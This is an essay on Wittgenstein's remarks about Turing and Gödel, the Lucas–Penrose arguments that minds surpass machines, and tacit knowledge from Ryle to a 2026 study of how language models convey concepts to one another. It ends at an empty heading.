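In 1947 Wittgenstein wrote: "Turing's 'machines'. These are humans who calculate." Stuart Shanker takes this as a criticism. *What Does "Computing" Mean?*, an online essay about Shanker's paper, explains that he separates Turing's mathematics, which Wittgenstein could accept, from the philosophy Turing attached to it. On this reading, a process may fit a rule without following it. Someone who calculates can cite the rule to justify a step, correct a mistake or teach a beginner. A machine only produces results, and people supply the standard for judging them right or wrong.

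This is convincing for the simple machine of 1936, which cannot cite a rule, but it does not settle whether a device that explains and corrects its own work is following rules. According to the same essay, Turing held that such a device might meet all the tests we apply to people who calculate, and that whether one does is an empirical question. Shanker's Wittgenstein would answer that this changes the subject from following rules to causes and effects. But in the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein also judges whether a pupil has understood by what the pupil goes on to do, so it is not obvious that he can refuse to apply the same test to a machine.

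Floyd reads the remark as a fair description of Turing's method. When Turing wrote his paper, a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living, and he worked out what such a person does with pencil and paper. He allows only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look almost the same. Long rows of strokes are also a problem, because nobody can tell ten from eleven at a glance. Floyd therefore compares Turing's machine to a language-game, a simplified piece of human activity that makes one concept clear. On this view, Turing did not need a theory of the mind in 1936. Floyd also thinks that Wittgenstein's ideas influenced Turing, though the evidence is circumstantial.

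Right after the remark, Wittgenstein gives his own version of the kind of argument Turing had used. It starts with a numbered list of rules, each of which produces an endless row of digits, and then considers this rule: "For the nth digit, write the digit that rule n produces in place n." If this rule is already on the list as number 100, we can follow it for the first 99 places. In place 100, we would have to write the digit that rule 100 produces there, which is whatever we write. Nobody can follow that order, so a list of working rules cannot include this one.

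In Turing's paper, a machine that is supposed to test all machines gets into a similar circle when it reaches its own number. Wittgenstein's version supports Floyd's view that he accepted the mathematics. It also makes the limit easy to understand, because the rule fails at one particular place for a reason anyone can check.

### The notorious paragraph

Wittgenstein's remarks on Gödel have a much worse reputation. He wrote the best-known ones in 1937–38, and his editors printed them in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1956). In §8 of an appendix, someone claims to have constructed a proposition P in Russell's symbolism that can be interpreted as "P is not provable in Russell's system", and argues that P must be true and unprovable. If P were false, it would be provable, which "surely cannot be". And if P were proved, we would have proved that it is not provable.

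Wittgenstein asks what "true" means here. He says that in Russell's system "true" means that the system proves P, and "false" means that it proves the opposite. P may be true in another system, but, he writes, "What is called 'losing' in chess may constitute winning in another game." He adds that if Russell's system did prove the opposite of P, we would presumably stop interpreting P as "P is not provable".

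The Stanford Encyclopedia collects the first reviews of Wittgenstein's remarks on Gödel. Georg Kreisel called the arguments "wild", and Michael Dummett thought the remarks were poor or mistaken. Reuben Goodstein, who had studied with Wittgenstein and whose theorem about sequences later became a standard example of incompleteness, thought they did nothing to clarify Gödel's work. Other critics complained that Wittgenstein confused truth with provability and overlooked Gödel's assumption that the system is consistent.

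Much of this is fair. Gödel's proof that neither P nor its negation is provable does not use the concept of truth, so a different account of truth cannot refute it. There is also evidence that Wittgenstein had read only Gödel's informal introduction, which describes a sentence that says it is itself unprovable. His notes of 1941 are flawed too, but by then he understood that the sentence is about numbers. His question about "true" does apply to the further claim that P is true but unprovable in the system. Gödel's readers need some reason for that claim, such as their belief that the system is consistent.

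Juliet Floyd and Hilary Putnam defended the paragraph in 2000. They consider what would happen if Russell's system proved the negation of P. If the system is consistent, it could then be true only of a structure with extra, "infinite" numbers, and a "proof" with an infinite code number is not a proof. We could therefore no longer translate P as "P is not provable", and Wittgenstein was right to say that we would give up this interpretation. Livingston accepts their view and adds that we can grant Gödel's result without believing that the human mind has mysterious access to truths beyond all formal methods.

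Timothy Bays replied in 2004 that the translation doesn't depend on what the system proves, because we understand P as a statement about the ordinary numbers. If the system proved the negation of P, we would conclude that it had proved something false. Similarly, when a map shows a bridge where there is none, we conclude that the map is wrong, not that the symbol for a bridge means something else.

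The choice between these views depends on what gives the signs of arithmetic their meaning. If only the rules of Russell's system do, Floyd and Putnam are right. But people also use numbers to count apples, and Rodych (1997), in *Wittgenstein on Mathematical Meaningfulness, Decidability, and Application*, finds that from 1937 Wittgenstein required a real mathematical calculus to have a use outside mathematics. By that standard, Russell's system alone does not settle what "number" means, which favours Bays.

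Mark Steiner and Victor Rodych objected that the defence misrepresents what Wittgenstein thought. Steiner argued in 2001, in reply to Floyd's earlier work, that her interpretation is what Wittgenstein *should* have said. Wittgenstein held that philosophers should not interfere with mathematical proofs, yet here he tried to refute one. He could have welcomed Gödel's theorem as evidence that "proof" and "truth" are family-resemblance concepts like "game". In 2003 Rodych used unpublished manuscripts, including Wittgenstein's sketch of Gödel's reasoning, to argue that Wittgenstein lacked the correct understanding that Floyd and Putnam attribute to him. Rodych also wrote the encyclopedia article, so its account of the evidence comes from one side of the dispute. Still, the defence requires Wittgenstein to have had a fairly technical point in mind, and his paragraph never mentions it.

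Rodych suggests that if Wittgenstein had understood the theorem, he would have denied that P is a proposition of Russell's system, because he accepted a mathematical sentence as a proposition only if we have a method for deciding it. Wittgenstein rejected the question of whether three 7s ever occur in a row in the decimal expansion of π for the same reason. He wrote that even God could find out only by calculating. He did accept the question of whether they occur in the first 10,000 places, because a calculation can settle it.

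They do occur there, before the two-thousandth place. If they occur in the first 10,000 places then they occur somewhere, so it is hard to see how asking whether they occur in those places could have made sense while asking whether they occur anywhere was not yet a question. P raises the same difficulty, since anyone who knows school algebra can understand the equivalent statement about a polynomial equation without having a method for deciding it.

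## Gödel's theorem as an argument about minds and machines, 1950 to 2026

Wittgenstein asked what it means to call Gödel's sentence true. Other readers argued that if we can see that the sentence is true, and a machine that follows the system's rules cannot prove it, then we seem able to do something the machine can't.

Turing (1950) called the argument from Gödel's theorem the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines. He discussed it in the article that introduced the *imitation game*, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He preferred to state the objection with his own 1936 theorem because it is directly about machines. Suppose machine A answers yes-or-no questions, and machine B is built to send A the question "Will B ever answer 'yes'?" and then give the opposite answer. A is wrong whichever answer it gives, so it can avoid a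 mistake only by never answering.

Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He admitted that we feel superior when a machine gets such a question wrong, but he thought we give too many wrong answers ourselves to be very pleased about it. He added that we would have beaten only that one machine, and another might answer the question correctly.

### Gödel's disjunction

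Gödel gave his own view in a lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951, first published in 1995. He concluded that either the human mind, even in pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the power of any finite machine", or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number equations, which no human proof could settle, or both. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not claim to have proved it.

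No formal system proves every true sentence of arithmetic without also proving false ones. So if people could in principle prove all the true ones, given unlimited time and paper, no machine could match what people can prove. Otherwise, there is at least one true sentence that people could never prove.

Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, objects that "everything people could in principle prove" is not a well-defined collection, so no theorem can establish anything about it. He adds that the same argument works for other collections, such as everything provable in *some* formal system that proves only truths. That collection contains every arithmetical truth, because we can always add a truth as an axiom. No single machine produces the whole collection, but some machine can produce any given sentence in it. In the same way, an endless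 succession of mathematicians might together surpass every machine even if each of them was a machine. Gödel's phrase "the human mind" could refer to one mathematician or to all of them.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could prove that the mind surpasses machines. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, goes like this:

1. A machine works by a finite number of definite rules, so the sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
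2. A machine that models a human mind must be able to do simple arithmetic.
3. It must also be consistent, because people are consistent apart from their mistakes.
4. By Gödel's theorem, there is then a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
5. We can see that G is true.
6. So this machine cannot do everything a mind can do, and neither can any other.

Lucas accepted that machines may be better than people at nearly everything else. He answered Turing that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior, and that one difference is enough to show they are not the same. He compared the dispute to a game in which a *mechanist*, someone who believes that the mind is a machine, first names a machine, and Lucas then finds its sentence G. The mechanist may add G to the machine, but the improved machine has a new sentence of the same kind.

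Lucas reported in 1961 that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to similar thoughts. Logicians who later wrote about his argument mostly rejected it. Raatikainen lists Hilary Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Solomon Feferman and Stewart Shapiro among its critics.

### Do we know that the machine is consistent?

Putnam objected in 1960 that Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. The machine can prove this conditional too, as in the proof of Gödel's second theorem. To get further than the machine, we have to know that its system is consistent.

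Sometimes it is very hard to know whether a formal system is consistent. Take Peano arithmetic and add an axiom saying that a certain polynomial equation has no whole-number solution. If the equation does have a solution, we can check it in Peano arithmetic by multiplying and adding, so the new system contradicts itself. If there is no solution, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. The system is therefore consistent exactly when the equation has no solution, and no algorithm can determine this for every equation.

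If Lucas asserts G for every machine he meets, he will sometimes be wrong. An inconsistent system proves everything, including G, which makes G false because G is equivalent to the claim that it has no proof. If he asserts G only for the consistent machines, he needs a way of recognising them all, which no machine has. He would then be assuming that people have an ability no machine has, which is what he set out to prove. Krajewski, in *Did Godel prove that we are not machines?*, similarly objects that the argument begs the question and even implies that Lucas is inconsistent.

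Lucas replied that he had to judge only the machines that a mechanist offers as models of the mind, and he thought it reasonable to say that our minds are consistent. He compared our contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions. We withdraw one of the two statements when somebody points out a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent system would let us assert anything. Gödel's second theorem rules out a formal proof of consistency inside the system, but not informal reasons like these. Lucas concluded that a machine that matches us must be consistent too.

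This is a fair reply to a mechanist who wants a consistent model, but it lets Lucas conclude only that G is true if the machine matches his mind. He cannot assert G outright without agreeing that he is that machine.

### Which machine?

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf argued that if I were a particular machine and knew it, I could work out that its sentence G is true, which the machine cannot do. So either I am not that machine or I do not know that I am. I may still be a machine without knowing which one. Gödel had allowed for this in his lecture. He thought a finite rule might produce every axiom we would find evident, but that we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produces is correct.

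Lucas insists that the mechanist must produce a definite model, "one he can specify, and will stick to". That is a reasonable rule for a debate, but mechanism could be true even if no mechanist can meet it. People had DNA sequences in 1951, even though nobody could write one out. Even if neuroscientists one day copied a whole brain into a computer, they might have the complete program without knowing whether the arithmetic it leads to is consistent.

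A more recent argument has the same gap. In *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes*, Ammon (2016) describes "creative systems", which respond to any program they are given by producing a correct result that the program never produces. Ammon concludes that no program can match a creative system's output. But this follows only if the system is given the program that matches it, which may never happen.

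Another reply to Lucas uses this sentence:

"Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence."

People usually credit C. H. Whiteley with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. He therefore cannot consistently assert it, so it is true, and the rest of us can say so. Nobody concludes from this that our minds differ in kind from his. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), compares Lucas's argument to a "logical conjuring-trick".

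A defender of Lucas can answer that Whiteley's sentence depends on the vague phrase "consistently assert" and is close to the liar paradox, while G is an exact statement about numbers. This is true, so Whiteley's sentence does not prove that Lucas has a limit like the machine's. But it is still a counterexample to Lucas's reasoning, because it shows that others may be able to assert something about a person that the person can't, without being more capable.

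### Penrose's second attempt

The mathematician Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in 1989 and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). As Avron explains, Lucas wanted to show that brains and the laws of physics cannot account for the mind, while Penrose denies only that the mind's activity is computation. On Penrose's view, the mind may be entirely physical if physics includes processes that no computer can imitate.

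The new version is designed so that nobody has to examine a system and judge whether it is consistent:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything mathematicians can prove beyond doubt.
2. Mathematicians know that their methods prove only truths. On this supposition, then, F proves only truths.
3. Add the supposition to F as an axiom, and call the result F′. If the supposition is true, F′ also proves only truths, so its Gödel sentence is true.
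4. Mathematicians have now proved that sentence from the supposition. If F captures all their methods, F′ must be able to prove it too.
5. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence if it is consistent. So the supposition is false, whichever system F is.

David Chalmers argued in 1995 that the trouble lies in the assumption that we know our own methods to be sound. This assumption leads to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "Mathematicians cannot prove this sentence beyond doubt." If they could prove it, it would be true, because their methods prove only truths, and then they could not prove it. So they can't prove it, which is what the sentence says. But this reasoning looks like a proof of it. The contradiction arises without any mention of machines, so when another argument derives a contradiction from the same assumption, we can't blame the supposition that mathematicians are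 machines.

Tarski avoided such contradictions by arranging languages in levels, so that no language contains its own word "true". Koellner (2018) says in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that Penrose needs notions of truth and absolute provability without such levels. Koellner describes a system for them, DTK, in which Gödel's disjunction is provable. This partly answers Avron, since it shows exactly which assumptions are enough for the disjunction, though someone still has to argue that they are true of people. Penrose's argument does worse, since *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can express it in a straightforward way. The same paper finds a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of what it calls a pathological feature.

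### What the proofs of 2026 bear on

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different, a result about a limit on calculation. Take a square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Its *determinant* is ad − bc and its *permanent* is ad + bc. For a larger table, both combine products that take one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but there is a quick way to find the determinant without going through them all, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut if we may only add and multiply, because as the table grows, the number of steps must eventually exceed any fixed power of the number of rows.

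Two AI companies announced proofs of VP≠VNP, an open problem since 1979, on the same day. *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the company's proof, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that both companies' proofs end with a diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Gödel and Turing used the same kind of argument, so machines have now used a method like Gödel's to prove a theorem about what calculation cannot do.

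Gödel's theorem implies that a suitable formal system leaves some sentence undecided, but not that the famous open problems are among the undecided ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. The whole proof therefore lies inside one fixed formal system. If that system is consistent, Gödel's theorem applies to it, yet it still settles a question that mathematicians had worked on for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles answered it.

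A computer-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, so someone has to notice that it is not what Fermat meant. People usually do this checking now, but Gödel's theorem does not show that a machine could not.

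None of these proofs settles Gödel's disjunction, which concerns everything that people could ever prove. Any finite number of machine proofs is compatible with both possibilities. Solving a problem shows that it was not absolutely unsolvable, but infinitely many others remain. The proofs do weaken an informal argument for the mind's superiority. If machines had kept failing at problems that mathematicians then solved, that would have been some evidence that people can do something machines can't. Hard research problems in general no longer provide that evidence.

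### Programs that adopt new axioms

A program can move from one theory to a stronger one. It could start with Peano arithmetic and, at each stage, add an axiom stating that the theory so far is consistent. At each new stage it could then prove the Gödel sentence that it could not prove at the stage before. Lucas accepted that a machine could be programmed to do this.

The program's total output is still limited. Another machine can run the program and list everything it proves at any stage. If the program receives no outside input, this list contains the theorems of a single formal system, and if that system is consistent, Gödel's theorem applies to it. In this example, the program never proves that all its stages *taken together* are consistent. We could add a rule for that, but the enlarged program would have a gap of its own. Lucas correctly made this point in 1961 about a machine with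 a "Goedelizing operator".

Lucas was less successful against a machine that can withdraw its axioms. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested one that provisionally adopts unproved statements and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that it would still follow definite rules, so we could find a Gödel sentence for it too. But a program could claim of every program that it never stops, run them all in turn, and withdraw the claim about any that stops. It would withdraw each claim at most once, and the claims it never withdrew would be exactly the true ones. No formal system proves exactly these claims, since we could then use its proofs to decide which programs stop. The full set of claims the program ever makes wouldn't help Lucas either, because it includes false claims that are later withdrawn.

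So Lucas's premise that a machine's beliefs must be the theorems of some formal system is false if we count only the beliefs it ends up keeping. But the program can never determine which of its current claims are final. Mathematicians are in a similar position. Xena reports that three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have already been retracted because of a sign error.

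Lucas might say that a machine which handles such questions well is no longer a machine. At the end of his article, he considers systems too complicated for anyone to predict. He says that any system "not floored by the Goedel question" would not be a Turing machine, whatever its makers had built it from. But the program that withdraws its claims is a Turing machine, and a short one. If Lucas excludes such systems by definition, his conclusion follows from how he uses the word "machine" rather than from Gödel's theorem.

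### Does proposition 7 add anything?

Plus Magazine suggests that Wittgenstein's concern with how far language can describe itself, which the Vienna Circle discussed at length, may have prompted Gödel to ask similar questions about mathematics. But proposition 7 plays no part in the argument about minds, because G can be stated in the machine's language. Lucas objects that the machine cannot produce G as true. An absolutely unsolvable problem would likewise be an equation that anyone could write down. It would be a counterexample to Wittgenstein's remark at 6.5 that any question we can put has an answer, at least if "answer" means one that people could come to know.

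Benacerraf's machine cannot know which machine it is, somewhat as the subject in the *Tractatus* never finds itself in the world it describes. But other people could write down the machine's program and correctly identify it, and the machine could even print the program itself without recognising it as its own. Wittgenstein's call for silence would not help the machine, because its program can be stated.

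## Knowledge that resists being put into rules, 1949 to 2026

A machine's program can be printed out, but people do most things without following a written program. A comedian may sense which joke will work on a given night without being able to explain how. Philosophers call this *tacit knowledge*, knowledge that a person uses but does not, or cannot, put into words or rules. Arguments that people do not put such knowledge into words or rules are often mistaken for arguments that they cannot, which is a much stronger claim.

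### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it.

A cook can read and apply a recipe well or badly, and a good cook notices when the oven is too hot for the stated time. If every intelligent act required the person to consider a rule first, reading the recipe intelligently would require a second rule, about reading recipes. Considering that rule intelligently would require a third, and so on, and nobody could start cooking. So some intelligent acts don't come from considering a rule. One of Ryle's examples is a wit who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but has no recipe for either.

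Ryle also compares people who use concepts well but cannot state the rules for them to villagers who know their way around the parish but cannot draw a map of it. A surveyor can map the parish even if no villager can, so the argument proves little about the limits of language. The regress shows that people cannot consult a rule before every act, but not that there is any act for which nobody could write a rule.

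The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* considers the reply that the cook follows rules unconsciously. Ryle can agree if this means that the cook has practised enough not to need to rehearse the rules. If it means that a hidden mechanism applies the rules for the cook, we still have to explain how the mechanism applies them correctly.

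Nothing inside a pocket calculator considers the rule for carrying digits, but its engineers can state that rule, and the rule explains why the results are right. The encyclopedia article expresses doubt that such a process would still be thinking, which may be right. But people who want to build a machine with the cook's skill don't need the cook to consult rules. They only need rules to exist and somebody to find them, and Ryle's argument does not rule this out.

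### Faces, bicycles and traffic

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. For example, we can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. But he added that witnesses can convey some of this knowledge to the police by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. A witness who is lost for words can therefore still tell us quite a lot, so the limit depends partly on the means of expression.

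The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not, because they keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it. In the early 1970s Collins studied physicists who were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, without contact with a laboratory that had a working one. A certain wire had to be short, for example, and at first even some people whose lasers worked did not know this.

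*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the limits of our bodies and brains, as in riding a bicycle. A cyclist who leans at an angle θ while riding at speed v has to turn in a circle of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14.5 metres, and at twice the speed it is about 58. The rule fits on one line, but no beginner can work it out before hitting the ground. Collins imagined cycling in much weaker gravity, where the bicycle would fall so slowly that the rider could follow instructions.

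*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins thought people could get it only by living among those who have it. His example was riding a bicycle in traffic. Whether a driver who slows down is letting you go first depends on local custom, which differs between Amsterdam and Delhi and changes over the years. A guide to how Amsterdam drivers behave today would miss unusual cases and go out of date, but someone could still write it.

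### Unwritten, too long, or impossible

So when people call a skill inexpressible, it helps to ask which of several things they mean.

They may mean that no one has written it down. This was the trouble with the wire until somebody noticed it and said so.

They may mean that the full description is too long. In principle, a table could list the best move in every chess position. Programmers have made such tables for all positions with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion in total. For all 32 pieces, the number of positions has about 45 digits, and nobody could store the table. This limit depends on storage capacity, and it would disappear if someone found a short rule for perfect play.

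The rule for balancing a bicycle is short and already in print, but reading it does not teach anyone to ride. People who say that "words can't capture" a skill often mean only that reading a description does not give someone the skill, just as reading a description of the aroma of coffee does not let someone smell it.

The strongest claim is that no finite text, however long, could capture such knowledge. An argument like Turing's about programs shows that this is true of some things. If we number all possible jokes and all possible written rules for sorting jokes into funny and unfunny, we can sort each joke differently from the rule with the same number. The resulting sorting differs from every written rule on at least one joke, so no written rule produces it.

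But nobody has shown that anyone's sense of humour is like that. A person hears only finitely many jokes in a lifetime, so a list of that person's verdicts is a trivial rule that reproduces all of them, but it can't predict the verdict on the next joke. A useful rule would be much shorter than the list and still get the next joke right, and whether one exists depends on the skill.

### Dreyfus and the machines that learned

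The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used doubts about rules to argue against artificial intelligence in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers at the time mostly gave computers explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus thought they were assuming that all human knowledge can be formalised, and that the world divides into facts that make sense independently of each other. He and his brother Stuart later wrote that Wittgenstein had given this picture its pure form in the *Tractatus*.

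Dreyfus's main argument is about context. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used the example "The box was in the pen", said of a boy who has found his toy box. To translate this, a program has to work out that "pen" means a playpen. We could give it a rule that compares sizes. But in a spy story a tiny box might be hidden in a writing pen, so the program also needs a rule for recognising spy stories, and another for spy stories told to children. Each rule needs a further rule to determine when it applies. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they are already in some situation, with a body, needs and interests that make certain things matter, while a computer that only follows rules has no such starting point.

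Much of what happened next supported Polanyi's claim. In the 1980s companies built *expert systems* by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into IF-THEN rules. These worked in some narrow areas but failed as a general approach to AI. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, treats the failure as a large-scale test that confirmed the claim.

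Dreyfus's doubts about computers held up less well in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using a very fast search and mostly hand-written rules for judging positions. It won without anyone having put Kasparov's own skill into rules.

Learned networks posed a stronger challenge. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes little by little until the results improve. A *language model* is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. No one gives it a rule for when "pen" means a playpen, yet current models interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly. This supports Dreyfus's claim about rules, since programmers had tried for decades to state them and failed, but it defeats his conclusion about machines. Fenoglio (2026) points out in *Asymmetric Communication* that Dreyfus also doubted networks,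 because he thought they too left out what it is to be situated in a world. A model can do without that for Bar-Hillel's sentence, at least.

A trained network is itself a text, so engineers have written the skill down, though in a form that nobody can use as advice. The network's parameters fit on a disk, and a short program applies them. One model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly two steps of arithmetic per parameter for each piece of a word. A person doing the same arithmetic with pencil and paper, at one step per second, would finish the first piece in a little over 4,000 years.

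### Is the obstacle structural?

Cheng nevertheless argues that tacit knowledge cannot be written down, and that the reason is its structure and not its length.

One argument that readable rules cannot capture a language model's valuable abilities relies on an unproven premise, that all expert systems are weaker than language models. Readable rules that described everything a model does would together amount to an expert system, so if the premise were true, no such rules could exist. The expert systems people built were weaker. But a rule set that fully described a language model would be a vastly larger expert system than any of them, and the record of the 1980s is not evidence of how well it would do.

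The other argument uses Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi* who carves an ox with perfect ease. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment ago, which depends on the earlier angle. Cheng concludes that these conditions are "continuously coupled" and that no number of separate IF-THEN rules can capture them. Cheng means this to correct Collins, who thought the cyclist's problem was only one of speed.

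Mutual dependence is not enough to defeat written rules. Suppose the best values of two quantities are

x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2.

Each value depends on the other. If both start at 0, applying the two rules repeatedly takes them to 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. After ten rounds the error is about 0.002. Similarly, the planets all pull on each other, and astronomers describe this with a few lines of equations that a computer solves in small steps.

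Cheng compares such approximations to a mosaic copy of an oil painting, which never becomes the painting however small the tiles. But Ding's hand has limited precision too, and a description finer than its tremor would leave out nothing that affects the cut. And language models, Cheng's main example of continuously coupled systems, run on digital computers that store each parameter with a fixed number of digits. If discrete rules were incompatible with this kind of skill, the models could not have it.

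Cheng also grants that, in theory, a thick enough manual could describe Ding's art, which puts it back among the things that are too long to write. This leaves the more modest claim that for some skills, no description short enough for a person to read and follow gives good results. This seems quite plausible, but it has to be checked skill by skill, and intuition is not a safe guide. Cheng observes that we can see a watermelon's shape is more like a cantaloupe's than a banana's, although no geometrical term fits a watermelon exactly. But we can reach the same conclusion with a very short rule, by dividing each fruit's length by its width and comparing the results.

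### Passing a concept from one model to another

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tried to measure how well words can carry a concept from one language model to another. Their test has four steps:

1. A model receives an instruction, such as "Does this joke end with a surprise?", and labels some texts "yes" or "no".
2. A second model sees the texts and labels but not the instruction. It writes the instruction that it takes to be behind the labels.
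3. The first model labels new texts twice, once under each instruction.
4. The researchers calculate how much one set of labels reveals about the other.

They express the result in bits of *mutual information*. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, two sets of labels that always match score 1 bit, and two that match half the time, as they would by chance, score 0. A match on 90% of the texts gives about 0.53 bits, and a match on 62% gives about 0.04.

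The second model's instruction has to work on new texts, so the model can't do well with one that merely sounds like the original. But thirty labels fit many different rules, as Wittgenstein's example of the pupil told to "add 2" illustrates. The test therefore relies on both models finding the same rules natural, and a mistaken rule also scores well if both find it natural.

The researchers also developed a way to search for the best instruction. They collect short phrases that may help, keep the combinations that improve the results, and estimate how many phrases they have missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If the search has found 40 different phrases, 12 of them once and 5 twice, the estimated total is 40 + (12 × 11)/(2 × 6) = 51, so about 11 are still missing. The estimate covers only phrases that such a search could find, and so leaves out other changes, such as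 a change in the tone of the whole instruction.

The main result concerns 1,270 concepts from eight fields, including humour, fiction, news pages, peer review and patents. The researchers ran fourteen models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, plotted each concept's score against the models' general ability, and checked whether the curve levelled off.

| Shape of the curve | Concepts | Typical example |
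|---|---|---|
| Levels off above a threshold | 321 | A joke's set-up and punchline |
| Still rising at the strongest models | 884 | The consistency of a fictional world |
| Levels off below the threshold | 65 | A distinct comic persona |

Spangher and colleagues conclude that models can already convey the 321 concepts to each other, that future models may be able to convey the 884, and that the 65 face a limit.

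The appendices make this picture much less clear. The curves show how well each model's labels agree with the consensus of the other models when all of them work from four wordings of the concept's definition. They do not show how well a second model recovered an instruction. So "transmissible" here means roughly that different models read the same definition in the same way, which is related to passing on a concept but is not the four-step test.

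The result also depends on the threshold, which is the average score of the three strongest models on simple rules that a program can check, such as "This text contains at least one question mark". It ranges from 0.36 for patents to 0.79 for humour. A concept that levels off at almost exactly 0.70 therefore fails in humour but passes in press releases, where the threshold is 0.63. All 65 concepts are in the four fields with the highest thresholds.

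For the 884 concepts, "may be able to" means that the researchers ran out of models before the curves stopped rising. In 99% of these cases the fitted curve does not determine where the rise will end. When the researchers left out the strongest model on each curve, 106 of the 321 successful concepts moved into the rising group. The count of 65 also depends on how the models are spaced along the scale of ability, and two other scales gave 12 and 273. When the researchers analysed each half of the texts separately, only 15 of the 65 concepts fell below the threshold in both halves. These results give some evidence that a group of difficult concepts exists, but very little about which concepts belong to it.

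The group is tied to social identity, but only loosely. The researchers classified 23% of the group's 65 concepts as being about identity and social groups, compared with 6% of the other concepts. They put about fifty of the 65 in other categories.

### Who finds these concepts difficult?

Testing GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the fourteen models, did not settle whether they were too weak. It lifted none of the 65 concepts above the threshold, but it also lifted only one of 65 comparison concepts from the other two groups. It was more accurate than the fourteen on the simple planted rules yet agreed less with their consensus, so a more accurate model can score lower on this measure.

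Human agreement is a more informative comparison. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of it for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of them (76%). Most of the studies correct for lucky guesses. With this correction, two people who agree on 90% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, score (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Annotators judging whom a dark-humour meme was aimed at, for example, scored 0.72. But studies also exist for 679 concepts in the two more successful groups, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. In one study of how funny people find short texts, the score was only 0.12.

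The researchers conclude that how far a concept can be put into words depends on who, or what, has to carry out the instruction. That seems right, and it counts against treating the 65 concepts as unsayable. Almost all the high human scores came from trained coders with a written codebook, which is a set of rules, so somebody had put those concepts into words that worked for people with a certain background and some practice. The models may lack that background, or the researchers may not have given them an equally good codebook.

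Some humour concepts were difficult simply because the researchers had tested them on short jokes from Reddit, which cannot contain a persona that a comedian has kept up for years. When they used longer published humour pieces, one model's average recovery for the difficult humour concepts rose from 0.022 to 0.064 bits, while recovery for the comparison concepts fell from 0.056 to 0.045 bits. Parody and satire were among the concepts that improved most. In Collins's terms this knowledge was relational, because nobody had shown the model examples of what the words describe.

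Examples helped little where definitions failed, even though people can often show what they can't tell. Adding four labelled examples to the definition raised recovery by only 0.006 bits in the two models where it helped on average, and giving the second model ninety labelled texts instead of thirty did not help. But ninety labels provide much less practice than an apprenticeship, and Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether some longer message would work.

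### Two proposals for AI

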